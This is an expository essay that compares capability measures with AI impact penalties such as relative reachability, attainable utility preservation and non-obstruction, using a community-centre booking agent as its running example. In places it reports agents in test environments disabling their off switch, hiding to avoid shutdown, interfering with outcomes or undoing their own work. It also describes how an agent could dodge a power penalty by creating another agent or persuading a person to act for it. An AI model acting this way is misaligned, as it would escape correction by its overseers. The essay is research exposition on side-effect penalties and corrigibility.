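Most researchers who set out to measure capabilities have measured functionings as a substitute. Al-Janabi gives the example of researchers who ask survey respondents whether they have been assaulted and treat the answer as evidence of their capability to avoid bodily harm. The substitution works best for severe poverty because, as Robeyns points out, people rarely choose to be undernourished. It works badly for a community centre, where most people who stay away from any given activity do so by choice.

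### Asking people what they are able to do

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they are able to do and be. ICECAP-A, a questionnaire for adults in general, has one question on each of five areas of life: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Each question has four possible answers, from no capability to full capability. According to *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A*, the questionnaire's statements use phrases such as "I am able to" and "I can have", so that people report what is open to them.

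Al-Janabi tested whether people distinguish what they can do (capability) from what they do (functioning). He changed the questionnaire to ask about both in each area, and posted it to 1,627 people in the UK as part of a survey of families affected by meningitis. 943 people completed at least one pair of answers, giving 4,637 pairs. Capability was higher than functioning in 12% of the pairs and equal to it in 86%. In the other 2%, people reported doing more than they were able to do, which is logically impossible.

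Of the 895 people who answered every question, 34% reported a gap between capability and functioning in at least one area. The gap was most common for achievement, at 17%, and least common for attachment (love, friendship and support), at 8%. When capability was higher than functioning, the difference was only one level in 92% of cases.

People in poor health were more likely to report a gap. For enjoyment, 19% of them did, compared with 8% of those in full health. It seems unlikely that so many ill people were choosing to enjoy life less than they could. Al-Janabi suggests that some of them reported abilities they regard as their own, whether or not their present circumstances let them use those abilities. In the same way, Ana might say she is able to swim because she knows how, even though she can't get home from the pool. The study didn't ask people why they reported a gap, so it could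 reflect either a free choice or an obstacle.

The questionnaire seems to measure some aspect of freedom. *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* describes interviews with 418 people in the UK. Their ICECAP-A scores were slightly more closely related to how free they felt than measures of health and happiness were. But the scores did not distinguish people by how deprived their neighbourhood was, so the questionnaire may fail to detect a loss of local options.

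A questionnaire this broad is also insensitive to single options. Losing the choir would probably not move Ana from "a lot" of enjoyment to "quite a lot", so all three booking plans might leave her score unchanged. The questionnaire is better suited to measuring large restrictions. *Braving the waves* used it in seven European countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, because the pandemic and government responses were limiting how people could live.

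Asking only whether people are able to do something can also miss how burdensome it is. Ana might truthfully say that she is able to go swimming even if reaching the pool takes two buses and a long walk, and so might someone who lives across the road from it. To tell them apart, researchers would also need to ask how much time, money and effort each option takes. Without those questions, an agent that moved the session to a more remote pool would appear to have changed nothing.

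### Inferring capability from several achievements

Another approach uses statistics to estimate capability from a range of functionings. In a *latent-variable model*, capability is a quantity θ that nobody observes directly but that influences several things they do observe. For each observed achievement k, the model assumes that

achievement k = λₖ × θ + eₖ,

where λₖ is how strongly the achievement depends on capability and eₖ covers everything else, including personal choice. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how able people are to take part in local life, and knows how often they attend courses, meet friends and use the library. Someone who does very little of one but a lot of the others probably made a choice. Someone who does little of all three gets a low estimate of θ.

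The method assumes that a person's choices differ from one achievement to the next and so roughly cancel out. But a person who devotes herself to her work may give up courses, friends and the library, and the model would count this single decision as a lack of capability. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct the error, because it comes from the assumption about eₖ.

In Al-Janabi's survey, people with and without a degree reported very similar functionings in all five areas, but those with a degree tended to report higher capabilities. A model based only on functionings would rate the two groups about equally and could miss a real difference in capability. Adding education to the model as a cause of capability might correct this, but the researcher would need other evidence that education gives people more options, because people with a degree may simply have been better at telling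 the survey's questions about capabilities from those about functionings.

The choice between the two measures could affect public spending. In this survey, capability varied more with education, and functioning varied more with health. Al-Janabi concludes that a government may find investing in education more attractive if it wants to expand capabilities, and investing in health care more attractive if it wants to improve functionings.

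### Computing the set from resources and constraints

In the third approach, the analyst calculates what a person could do instead of asking her to imagine it. Fayard, Mazri and Tsoukiàs treat this as an optimisation problem. The analyst lists the actions open to a person and what each requires, including money, time and shared resources such as roads and parks. The analyst also estimates how much each action contributes to aspects of the person's welfare, such as health and pleasure. A computer then searches for the combinations of actions that the person has the resources for and that no other feasible combination beats. One combination beats another if it is at least as good in every aspect and better in at least one. The unbeaten combinations form the *Pareto frontier*, which serves as the person's capability set.

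Fayard and colleagues' worked example has two invented citizens, Alice and Bob, in a city with a home district, a park, a centre and a workplace. Both have 24 hours and no money to spend, but Alice has a car and Bob doesn't. They compute each person's frontier, remove one shared resource, and compute it again. Closing the direct road from home to work makes Alice's frontier slightly worse but doesn't change Bob's. Destroying the park hurts both, because neither can then reach the combinations with the best health.

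A conventional cost-benefit analysis misses this difference. Alice drives the road about eight times a week, and the detour adds 30 minutes to each trip. At €0.11 a minute for her time, the closure costs her about €3.77 a day. Fayard and colleagues value the park at €3.75 a day, using the price of a gym pass and of the carbon the park's trees absorb. The two losses look almost equal in money, and the total doesn't show who bears them.

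By the same calculation, cancelling an evening swim would take nothing away from Ana if she has no way home. The calculation also counts the burden of using an option, because two hours on a bus are two hours she can't spend on anything else. But Fayard and colleagues hold everything else fixed in the example, which leaves out some indirect effects. Traffic from a closed road moves to other roads, as they say, and might delay Bob's bus.

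The analyst also has to decide which actions and which aspects of welfare to include. A study of the loss of a park will exaggerate the loss if it omits a second park nearby, but no study can include every action. If the only aspects of welfare are nutrition and health, fasting in protest is never on the frontier, because eating is better for both. It can be on the frontier if the analyst adds expressing a political opinion as another aspect.

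Comparing two frontiers is easy when one is better everywhere, but they often cross. Their November 2025 paper joins the capability approach to the economists' work on ranking option sets, and offers a formula for such cases. Fayard and colleagues take the whole region at or below the frontier, give each point in it a weight that depends on its value to the person, and add up the weights:

Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, over every point a that some option in A equals or beats in all aspects.

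The function v gives the value the person places on a point, and φ determines how much extra weight the more valuable points get. The paper compares three sets of options. Each option has a score in each of two aspects, and its value is the sum of the two scores.

| Options in the set | Best option | φ = v | φ = v² | φ = √v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (10, 3) | 13 | 195 | 1,540 | 74.0 |
| B: eight options from (1, 8) to (8, 1) | 9 | 204 | 1,302 | 84.0 |
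| C: (2, 10) and (5, 5) | 12 | 210 | 1,476 | 83.5 |

Each version of φ gives a different winner. Squaring favours A, which has the single best option, and taking the square root favours B, which has the widest spread of moderately good options. A designer could therefore reverse an agent's judgement by changing φ. The paper leaves finding out a person's φ to future work.

### Who chooses the list, and who sets the weights

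Each of these approaches needs a list of the functionings that matter. *Enhancing the capabilities of forcibly displaced people* lists the ten central capabilities that Nussbaum proposes. Three concern survival and the body (life, bodily health and bodily integrity), and three concern the mind (emotion, practical reason, and the use of the senses, imagination and thought). The other four are play, affiliation, relations with other species, and control over one's environment. Nussbaum thinks all governments should aim to secure all ten. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) interprets her as allowing others to add to the list, but holding that a society that drops any of the ten violates human dignity.

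Sen declines to give a list of capabilities. He thinks the right list depends on the context, and that researchers should work with communities to find out what people value. The designers of ICECAP-A took a similar approach. *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A* reports that they drew the five areas from 36 interviews with members of the public and settled the wording in another 18.

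An open list of capabilities can include something as local as a neighbourhood choir, and Fayard, Mazri and Tsoukiàs welcome this flexibility. But it also lets assessors leave out whatever their project damages. An AI developer would find omitting such damage harder if they had to report on all ten of Nussbaum's capabilities, although "play" and "affiliation" are too broad to settle whether Ana's centre should keep choir or swimming.

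Weights raise the same problem. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* used ICECAP-A with parents in China. The Chinese version replaces "love/friendship" with "kindness", but no Chinese weights existed, so the researchers scored the parents' answers with weights from the UK public. The scores therefore combine what Chinese parents said about their lives with what British people consider important.

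Most people agree that safe water is important, but they disagree about how much access to culture is worth, and averaging their weights doesn't remove the disagreement. Comim, Anand and Fennell, in *Social Choice, Agency, Inclusiveness and Capabilities*, report that, according to research on collective choice, no ideal rule exists for combining different people's priorities. Robeyns also points out that the capability approach doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing one person with another.

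### Two tests for AI systems

London and Heidari avoid a single set of weights by using minimum levels and separate life goals. They propose two conditions that any interaction between an AI system and a person must meet to be morally permissible. The conditions also protect people who never use the system, such as a job seeker rejected by a screening program.

The first condition concerns basic entitlements. Each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities has a minimum level, which can depend on a person's characteristics, such as a profound disability. If a person has at least one achievable way of living that meets all ten minimums before the interaction, she must still have one afterward. This is a weak test, since an interaction could remove all her other options and still pass. All three of the booking agent's plans pass easily.

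The second condition protects what the person herself considers a good life. Let v(b) list how well a way of living b serves each of her goals, and let M contain the ways of living in Q that no other beats. If Q′ is her capability set after the interaction, the condition is:

for every b in M, some b′ in Q′ serves each of her goals at least as well as b does.

Ana's table illustrates this if we assume that she can reach every activity and treat the rows as three goals she has at the same time, rather than as preferences of which she will have only one. Spanish then scores (10, 3, 2), swimming (2, 10, 6) and choir (4, 5, 10). None of these beats another, but Spanish beats both Italian and Portuguese. Plan 1 passes because it keeps all three unbeaten activities. Plan 2 fails because no remaining activity matches swimming on every goal, and plan 3 fails because none matches choir on every goal.

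Effective freedom also favoured plan 1, but the second condition is stricter. Suppose the centre also has a Spanish singing class that scores (7, 3, 7). It isn't the best activity for any single goal, so losing it wouldn't reduce effective freedom. Yet no other activity scores at least as high on all three goals, so an agent that cancelled the class would violate the condition. Variety therefore counts to the extent that it lets people combine their goals in different ways, but the number of options alone doesn't count. London and Heidari regard new options that serve none of a person's goals as only a weak benefit.

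They intend v to reflect a person's considered values, not passing preferences such as which pencil to sign a form with. They also separate goals from the means to them. For one person fishing is part of a good life, while for another it is one of many ways to be close to nature. An exercise class could replace swimming for Ana if she swims only to keep fit, but not if she loves swimming itself, and an agent can't learn from a timetable which is true.

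London and Heidari aim to give ethicists and engineers a shared vocabulary. They do not currently intend developers to turn their conditions into code that checks systems automatically, which they expect would be difficult both ethically and technically. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) also applies Nussbaum's version of the approach to AI, and other researchers, inspired by Sen, have developed a numerical measure of human power that an AI agent could use.

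Any test that starts from what people can do now can miss harm to those who can do little. If Ana can't get home from the pool, cancelling swimming passes both of London and Heidari's conditions. An agent looking for the least harmful cancellation would therefore tend to choose activities that people without cars, money or childcare already can't reach. If the council then put on a later bus, Ana would have no swimming to go to. London and Heidari's model wouldn't count that loss, because it describes a person's capabilities only at the time of the interaction.

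## Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

London and Heidari rely on people to apply their two conditions. AI safety researchers have instead looked for a penalty that an agent can compute itself, without a list of capabilities or a table of anyone's preferences. In the two best-known proposals, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP), the agent compares what it could still achieve after an action with what it could have achieved otherwise.

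### States that the agent can no longer reach

Krakovna and colleagues start from how easily the agent can get from one state to another. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy for reaching y,

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get there and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 0.9, a state that is two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, delay doesn't matter, and reachability is the probability of ever getting there.

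The simplest penalty of this kind is 1 − R(actual state; baseline state), which grows as the baseline becomes harder to reach from the actual state. It doesn't depend on the size of an irreversible change. An agent that breaks one vase can't return to the baseline, so it receives the maximum penalty, and breaking another ninety-nine doesn't increase it. Krakovna and colleagues show the problem in a small grid where a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the short path, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the right and could push it back, but it would then be on the opposite side of the box from where it started. The agent can't restore the exact starting arrangement in either case, so both paths carry the same penalty and it takes the short one.

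*Relative reachability* looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d(actual, baseline) = the average, over all states s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0).

Relative reachability measures how much harder each state has become to reach and ignores states that have become easier. Pushing the box into the corner now incurs a larger penalty, because it rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else.

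If γ is 1 and nothing depends on chance, each reachability is either 0 or 1, and relative reachability is the share of all states that the agent has put out of its own reach. Like counting options, this measure has the weakness that its result depends on how finely the designer divides the world into states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value access to some states much more than others.

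Unlike a count of options, relative reachability doesn't let a gain cancel out a loss. If an agent replaces the swimming session with a yoga class, the number of activities stays the same, but every state in which somebody is swimming still counts as lost.

### Three baselines for a vase on a conveyor belt

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of measure. In another grid, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The designer rewards the agent for taking the vase off the belt and wants it to do nothing after that.

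With a *starting-state baseline*, the agent compares the world with how it was at the beginning, when the vase was intact. This works well for the vase, because saving it keeps the world close to how it began. But suppose the belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once she eats it, the agent can never again reach a state that contains the sushi, so it can avoid a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. This is *interference*, which means preventing changes that other people or natural processes would have caused. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, both relative reachability and attainable utility led to interference with this baseline.

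With an *inaction baseline*, the agent compares the current world with how it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the vase breaks in that world, so an agent that saves it departs from the baseline and is penalized at every later step. The agent can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Undoing the effects of one's task in this way is called *offsetting*.

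Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent this. At each step, the agent compares the result of its action with the result of doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back would count as a new change and be penalized again.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing at that step would lead to the same result. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, in which the agent simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for a while, simulates doing nothing throughout, and compares the two.

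Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline for measuring side effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect.

### From states to goals

Computing relative reachability exactly requires an estimate for every pair of states, which is impractical outside very small worlds. AUP replaces the list of states with a list of N auxiliary goals, written as reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent can expect for goal i if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. With ∅ for doing nothing, Turner and colleagues define

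Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Q_N(s, a) − Q_N(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Q_N(s, ∅)

AUP reward(s, a) = task reward(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the overall size of the auxiliary rewards. Otherwise, doubling every auxiliary reward would double the penalty without changing the goals. The number λ sets how cautious the agent is.

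Suppose an agent could attain values of 10 and 6 on two auxiliary goals if it did nothing, and 7 and 8 if it took some action. The penalty is 3 + 2 = 5 and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16. With λ at 0.67, the scaled penalty subtracts about 0.21 (0.67 × 5/16) from the agent's task reward.

Relative reachability is a special case of this approach, with one goal for reaching each state and a penalty only for losses. But AUP doesn't need a goal for every state, and the designer doesn't have to include the goal that people care about. Turner and colleagues expect that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

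### Why gains cost as much as losses

The vertical bars in the penalty mean that the agent is penalized for becoming better at an auxiliary goal as well as for becoming worse at it. Turner and colleagues penalize gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to do what people want. Suppose an agent in a factory predicts that its designers will switch it off unless it hides. Once off, it can attain nothing for any goal, so hiding raises its attainable utility for almost all of them. If only losses counted, the agent could hide without penalty.

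Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in a test where an agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses generally disabled it, while those penalised for any change did not. The result depends on how the designer models an interruption, and it doesn't hold in a different test where interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalising gains makes it harder for an agent to bring about improvements that people want.

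### The five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions or do nothing, and it has at most 20 steps.

| Gridworld | The agent's task | The side effect to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Options | reach a goal square | pushing a crate into a corner for good |
| Damage | reach a goal square | bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth |
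| Correction | reach a goal square | disabling the off switch, which would otherwise end the episode after two steps |
| Offset | save a vase from a conveyor belt | putting it back on the belt |
| Interference | reach a goal square | blocking a pallet on its way to a person |

The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing the task. The researchers' own scoring, which the agent couldn't see, subtracted 2 points for a side effect. In Correction, an agent can't both reach the goal and leave the switch alone, so its best option is to leave the task unfinished.

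The agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The discount factor was 0.996 and λ was 0.67. It trained for 6,000 episodes, acting at random in the first 4,000.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
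| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Most of the failures follow from the design choices above. The version without rollouts fails Correction because it compares an action with only one step of inaction. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch immediately, it can attain 250. If it does nothing for one step and then disables the switch, it can attain 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, although it would be 250 if the agent compared disabling the switch with being off.

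These results are weaker evidence for using goals instead of states than they might appear. The version of relative reachability in the table used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's better results to its stepwise baseline and its penalty for gains as well as losses, and they expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with both changes.

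The more surprising finding is that random goals worked at all. Five were enough in Options. If attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, we would expect to need a huge number of random goals to find one that happened to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues conclude that attainable utilities tend to rise and fall together, although each of these tiny worlds has only one side effect to avoid.

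The tests also showed that the penalty can stop the agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal square ends the episode, after which the agent can't attain anything for any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equals the scale, so finishing the task earns 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes, even when finishing would harm nobody.

### Future tasks and an open door

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar method from a simple idea about why side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. They therefore pay the agent a bonus for the tasks it could still do:

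bonus(s) = β × D(s) × the sum over tasks i of F(i) × Vᵢ(s).

Here F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is the agent's attainable utility for that task. The parameter β sets the importance of future tasks, and D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. Each task is to reach one particular state, and all tasks are equally likely.

On its own, this bonus leads to interference, because a future task might involve the customer's sushi. The researchers imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start, and they give the bonus for a future task only if both agents can complete it. In worlds without chance, each task contributes the smaller of the two agents' attainable utilities. The agent gets no bonus for keeping the sushi available, since the second agent couldn't have used it. The researchers prove that this removes the incentive to interfere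 in worlds without chance, where the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

In the experiments, the exact version of the method avoided both interference and side effects in every world it could handle, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An approximate version that uses a neural network could handle the puzzle and caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

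The second agent does nothing from the beginning, as in the inaction baseline. The researchers prefer this to the stepwise baseline because of an example in which an agent has to leave a house to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase inside if the agent leaves the door open. Under the stepwise baseline with a rollout, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The inaction baseline gives it a reason to close the door, because the comparison is with a world where it never opened the door.

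Going back to the inaction baseline brings back the risk of offsetting. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asks Turner why an agent should close the door, while an agent built to cure cancer shouldn't go on to kill as many people as the disease would have. Turner replies that the stepwise baseline is meant to make the agent accept how people respond to its actions, but that it treats people and the wind alike. He knows of no clean way to separate the two cases. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which agents undo their recent effects but not older ones, because other people may since have made decisions that rely on the older effects.

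The booking agent faces the same choice. If it cancels the choir's session to get its client a room, and the client then drops out, it should restore the session that afternoon. If it waits a month, the choir may have moved to a church hall, and restoring the old session could take the room from someone else.

### Larger worlds

SafeLife is a test suite that turns Conway's Game of Life into a game for AI agents. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) said that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds like this one.

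*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in worlds with billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. The agent had just one auxiliary goal. It first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward, although nobody had chosen it to mean anything. The researchers measured side effects by how far the agent's actions moved fragile green patterns from where they would otherwise have been.

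| Task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The researchers also tried a simple penalty for any difference from the starting state. An agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, where the green patterns don't change by themselves, but it consistently earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned nothing.

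AUP's success with a single auxiliary goal makes it harder to explain why the method works. If it worked by covering many goals that people might have, adding auxiliary goals should help, but in SafeLife, using more than two gave poor results. The researchers suspect that destroying patterns makes almost every goal harder to achieve, so measuring the effect on any one goal can reveal the damage. They also suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn its task.

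None of these experiments measured what another person could still achieve. The people in the gridworlds are moving objects without goals, and SafeLife measures damage to green cells.

### What researchers have done with AUP since

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, asked what problem such penalties solve. They imagine an agent that doesn't yet know its true goal and will hear it from its designer at some later time. If there is a probability p of hearing it at each step, the agent's best policy until then is to maximise, with extra discounting of the future,

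(1 − p) × its average reward now + p × its average attainable utility,

where both averages are over the goals it might turn out to have. The second term has the same form as Arrow's measure of freedom, except that here it is the agent that waits to learn what it should want. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent which maximises this term in a world it shares with people might stop them from correcting it.

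In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power. He had already become less hopeful about using AUP to restrain very capable systems. On the podcast AXRP, he predicted that competing firms would keep raising how much impact they allowed their agents to have until one of them allowed too much.

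Two later papers change how the penalty enters the agent's decision. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only losses. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an AUP-style penalty above the agent's ordinary task, so no amount of task reward can outweigh it.

In May 2026, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP for agents that use language models. They identify three limits of the original method. It requires attainable utilities for every auxiliary goal, it gives designers no principled way to choose λ, and it doesn't guarantee how often harm will occur. Their version keeps the sum of absolute differences but replaces the attainable utilities with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models:

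penalty(s, a) = the sum over overseers i of |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where a₀ is a cautious default such as doing nothing. After each action, someone or something reports a loss between 0 and 1, and the method updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target).

Suppose the target is a 5% rate of harm and η is 0.1. A harmful action, with a loss of 1, raises λ by 0.095, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful action, which is a harm rate of 1 in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that, over time, the average loss will not exceed the target, even if the situations the agent meets are chosen to defeat it.

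In tests on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software-engineering tasks, the method let weaker overseers constrain a stronger agent that was trying to cause harm. It also greatly reduced ethical violations on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games, while preserving reward. Violation rates were close to the targets in both cases.

This approach could make the penalty cover other people's options, because one overseer could estimate the value of Ana's best remaining activity and another could do the same for Ben. But the guarantee covers only losses that someone reports. If nobody tells the booking agent that Ana wanted to swim, λ will fall after the agent cancels her session.

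### AUP as a freedom ranking

AUP's list of attainable utilities, one for each auxiliary goal, has the same form as Foster's list of best-option values, one for each possible preference. Turner and colleagues don't relate AUP to the economists' freedom rankings.

Using random auxiliary goals amounts to assuming that any preference might arise. Under that assumption, Arrow's average becomes a form of counting, and so does the penalty. Suppose first that the agent computes the penalty from Ana's options instead of its own, and that each random goal gives every activity a value between 0 and 1. The expected value of the best of k activities is then k/(k + 1), which is 0.833 for five activities, 0.8 for four and 0.75 for three. On average, plan 1 lowers Ana's attainable utility by 0.083, and plans 2 and 3 lower it by 0.033 each. Plan 1 therefore ranks last, as it does under counting.

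If the auxiliary goals are Ana's three possible preferences, the result is reversed. The penalties are 0 for plan 1, 5 for plan 2 and 4 for plan 3. Random goals may be enough to stop an agent from wrecking a room, since a wrecked room makes almost every goal harder to achieve. They are much less useful for choosing between plans that each remove a few options, because those plans differ mainly in which goals they affect.

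Even when AUP uses the right goals, it combines the entries in its list differently from the way the freedom rankings do. The table compares plans 2 and 3 with two cases in which the centre also starts a singing class. Ana would value the class at 15 if she were a singer, but it would never be her best option if she were not.

| What happens | Change in Ana's best option as a language learner, swimmer, singer | Effective freedom, compared with no booking | Arrow's average, if all three are equally likely | AUP penalty before scaling |
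|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 2 | 0, −5, 0 | less | −1.67 | 5 |
| Plan 3 | 0, 0, −4 | less | −1.33 | 4 |
| Singing class only | 0, 0, +5 | more | +1.67 | 5 |
| Plan 2 and singing class | 0, −5, +5 | unranked | 0 | 10 |

AUP penalises the new class as much as the loss of swimming. The argument for penalising gains is that an agent might gain power and escape correction, which is a reason to limit the agent's abilities but not Ana's. Someone adapting AUP to measure other people's options would therefore have good reason to drop the penalty for those people's gains, and could keep a separate penalty for the agent's.

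AUP also adds up changes across goals, whereas effective freedom ranks one plan above another only if every preference agrees. AUP can therefore rank plan 3 as less harmful than plan 2, while effective freedom does not rank the two. But the sum may not show who or what bears the loss. With five auxiliary goals, losing 1 unit under each gives the same penalty as losing 5 units under one, and a large enough task reward can outweigh either penalty. As with Arrow's measure, the result depends on how the designer scales each goal relative to the others.

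The version of AUP that counts only losses comes closest to effective freedom. Its penalty is zero when no auxiliary goal has become harder to achieve. If the auxiliary goals are used as the list of preferences, this is also the condition for the new situation to offer at least as much effective freedom as the baseline. AUP applies its penalty to the agent's attainable utility, whereas non-obstruction applies a similar condition to a human's.

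### When the agent's abilities differ from other people's

That difference matters most for measuring what an agent takes from others. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise observes that AUP and the future-task method both protect the agent's own future options.

Suppose the booking agent has full access to the centre's timetable and can cancel or restore any session in one step. It is considering plan 2, which cancels swimming. One of its auxiliary goals gives a reward of 1 for each step on which swimming is on the programme. With a discount factor of 0.996, the agent could attain 250 for this goal by doing nothing. If it cancelled the session, it could restore it at the next step and attain 249. The change is 0.4% of the scale for that goal, so with λ at 0.67 the agent would lose less than 0.003 of task reward. If restoring a session took no time, plan 2 would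 carry no penalty.

Ana can't restore anything. If she turns out to be a swimmer, the value of her best option falls from 10 to 5. The agent could give the session back, but nothing in its reward makes it do so.

Filan raises this objection on AXRP. He says that when a robot breaks a vase, it seems bad because he can no longer use the vase, not because the robot can't. Turner accepts that convenience is a large part of the reason for measuring the robot's abilities, since designers know what actions a robot can take and would find it hard to list a human's. But he also argues that if people can still correct the agent, and the agent can still do what they really want, their losses are limited because they can tell it to put things right.

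Some evidence supports a weaker version of this reply, that the agent's abilities tend to rise and fall with other people's. For example, a crate stuck in a corner is stuck for people as well as for the agent. In the gridworlds and SafeLife, agents that protected their own ability to pursue arbitrary goals usually did less damage to things the designers cared about.

The reply is weakest when the agent can do things that people can't, as with the timetable. Turner recognises the general problem, noting that a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner. If an agent is much faster or stronger than a person, or has access that she lacks, its attainable utility is a poor guide to hers.

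It also assumes that the people who lose options can direct the agent. The client can tell the booking agent to restore the swimming session, but Ana isn't the client and may not know that an agent cancelled it. Turner's limit on losses applies to whoever is in charge of the agent, so it gives the least protection to the bystanders whose options are at issue.

An agent may also have distant effects that don't change its own attainable utilities, as Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli point out. If the booking agent works with only one centre, its attainable utilities may stay the same when displaced swimmers crowd the pool in the next town.

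Naiff and Goel argue that a powerful agent can change the world a great deal and still keep its ability to achieve its goals, because it has so many ways to achieve them. Penalizing the agent for gaining power itself should help, but they say it can avoid this penalty by creating a second agent that it doesn't control or persuading a human to act for it, because the measure doesn't count what either becomes able to do. AUP also doesn't penalize an agent for power that other people give it. If the council let the booking agent manage every hall in the town, the agent would have more ways to replace any session it cancelled, and its penalty for cancelling one could shrink even though Ana would lose as much as before.

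## Non-obstruction: measuring what the human can still attain

AUP measures what the agent can still achieve, so it can miss Ana's loss when the agent can restore a session but she can't. In 2020, Turner proposed a condition on the human's attainable utility instead, which he called *non-obstruction*. Carey and Everitt (2023) explain in *Human Control* that he suggested it as an underlying reason for wanting AI systems to be *corrigible*. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down, and doesn't manipulate them.

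An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals S if switching it on doesn't lower the human's attainable utility for any goal in the set:

V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off), for every goal P in S.

Here V_P(on) is the payoff the human can expect for goal P with the AI switched on, and V_P(off) is the payoff she can expect with it off, both over some reasonable period such as a year.

A graph can show this, with goals on the horizontal axis and the human's attainable utility for each goal on the vertical axis. Turner calls this the *attainable utility landscape*. It has one curve for the AI off and another for the AI on, and the AI is non-obstructive if the "on" curve never drops below the "off" curve anywhere in S. If the AI's only goal were making paperclips, the "on" curve would have a tall spike at "paperclips" and be close to zero almost everywhere else.

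### Donuts, dogs and pancakes

Turner illustrates the condition with a small game. A person decides whether to switch on an AI. If she leaves it off, she can choose donuts or dogs. If she switches it on, the AI chooses pancakes, donuts or dogs, and she has no further say. The table adds invented payoffs for three goals she might have.

| What she wants most | AI off | AI on, picks pancakes | AI on, picks donuts | AI on, picks dogs |
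|---|---|---|---|---|
| pancakes | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| donuts | 10 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| dogs | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

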